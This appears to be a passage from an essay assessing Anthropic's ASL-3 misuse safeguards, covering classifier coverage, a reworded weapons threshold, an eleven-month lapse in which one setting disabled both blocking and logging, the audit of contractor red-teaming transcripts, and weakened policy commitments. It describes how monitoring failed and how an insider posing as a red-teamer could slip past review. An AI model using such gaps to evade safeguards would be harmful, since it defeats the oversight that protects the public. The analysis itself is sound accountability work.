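The classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch but now appear to cover chemistry as well. *"Trust Us" Is Not a Control Surface*, an anonymous essay hostile to Anthropic, quotes the June 2026 launch announcement of Claude Fable 5 as describing classifiers for "cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation". The quotation doesn't mention radiological or nuclear weapons. It applies to one new model and doesn't show when Anthropic added chemistry or whether older models have the same coverage.

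Anthropic plans to apply ASL-3 protections to a wider set of uses within biology once its models reach a higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but it has since reworded that threshold. Until May 2026, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August Risk Report says that the company's models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

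Under the old wording, that admission might have been enough to require the expansion. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely, and whether a model can replace a world-class specialist is a clearer test than whether it can "significantly help". But a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing anyone, and thezvi worried that the new wording leaves out this possibility. The change also came when Anthropic's models were near the old threshold, which makes it look convenient even if the reasons were good. The stricter biology rules in Anthropic's latest models suggest that it may have widened the safeguards anyway.

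Short interactions have received less attention. More robust classifiers help here too, but Anthropic has not shown that the risk is small.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes cases of biological misuse, but it does not clearly show how the safeguards perform against real attackers. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only some of the Sonnet and Opus models had ASL-3 protections. The company's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, appeared in only one case, which was about copying the model, not weapons. This is mildly encouraging, but people had had much less time to misuse those models.

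### The gap that was missing from the list

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that the biological classifiers had not run on its platforms for human feedback for eleven months. This is the largest known failure of the ASL-3 safeguards, and it was not among the gaps Anthropic had admitted. The Next Web explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Losing both was especially bad because a second system, which reviews logged conversations, could not check the unlogged ones.

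Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during that period, about 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming by contractors, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teamers. Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would have given the attacker an excuse for asking dangerous questions, so Anthropic should have looked hardest at the red-teaming transcripts. Even with nothing found in a random 30, about 35 of the 378 transcripts could still have been bad. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest amount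 of work given the importance of the question.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument holds only if short interactions are not enough to help an attacker, and six months earlier the company had no confident view on that. The conclusion is probably still correct, because most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but the length of the conversations is not a strong reason for it.

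After the failure, Anthropic corrected its February 2026 rating of the relevant risk from its models from very low to low. The original rating had not considered the feedback platforms. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. In May 2025, it had written only in general terms that it was not claiming "total assurance". It now had a specific reason for that caution, since a safeguard that had survived thousands of hours of expert attack had failed because of one setting.

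### What Anthropic still withholds

Since May 2025, the Risk Reports have made Anthropic's general threat models clearer, though the most specific parts remain secret. Anthropic withheld the documentation for partner platforms, citing confidentiality. The cloud companies' own pages describe some of the rules on these platforms, but they don't show whether each platform meets the ASL-3 criteria.

Since July 2026, the RSP has required Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason. The same update reduced guaranteed access to the full version within the company from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Limiting access to sensitive material is reasonable for a growing company, but employees are among the few people who can notice that a redaction hides something important.

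For the August report, Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal documents. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour and could have published a more abstract version. Claude is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, but the company published the criticism and called it fair, which is some evidence that it redacts more than safety requires.

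thezvi at first doubted the value of the Risk Reports, but later thanked Anthropic for revealing a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose, assuming that it had not left out the worst. The contractor gap supports the view that the reports are useful, because outsiders would probably never have discovered the gap. It also shows the limits of relying on disclosure, since Anthropic can't disclose problems it hasn't noticed.

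### ASL-3 under the 2026 policy

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026, but changed what it promises about them. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve" them for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. GovAI reads this commitment as not depending on competitors. That reading fits the policy, which separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

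thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, went further and wrote that security must now protect against insiders as well. This is true only of the industry-wide recommendations. They call for protection against even the most privileged employees once AI can automate research, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Its actual security commitment remains at the ASL-3 level, where thezvi later described it as "stuck".

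The consequences of falling short are also weaker. Under version 2.2, if its ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to find an equally good stopgap or withdraw the model. Under version 3.4, it must keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. The policy also says Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic would therefore break its promise if it weakened ASL-3, but the policy doesn't say it would have to stop selling the model.

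The new promise is also more about effort than about the results the 2024 criteria required. In the Roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as those it already has, but only hopes and expects that they will remain robust to persistent misuse. It says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness because attackers keep adapting. This is honest, and no company could rule out better attacks. But safeguards that stay as rigorous as they were in 2025 can still become inadequate if attackers improve or the model becomes more dangerous.

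Anthropic now says the main elements of ASL-3 include access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence, "noteworthy security controls", and classifiers at least as robust as the "initial Constitutional Classifiers". Offline monitoring and rapid response, which were both part of the 2025 defences, are not on the list. Anthropic may still use both, since the word "include" leaves room for other elements.

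The minimum standard for classifiers is also hard to check. If "initial" means the launch version, Anthropic never published how long human attackers needed to beat it, so outsiders can't tell whether a later version is at least as robust, even if Anthropic publishes detailed results for that version.
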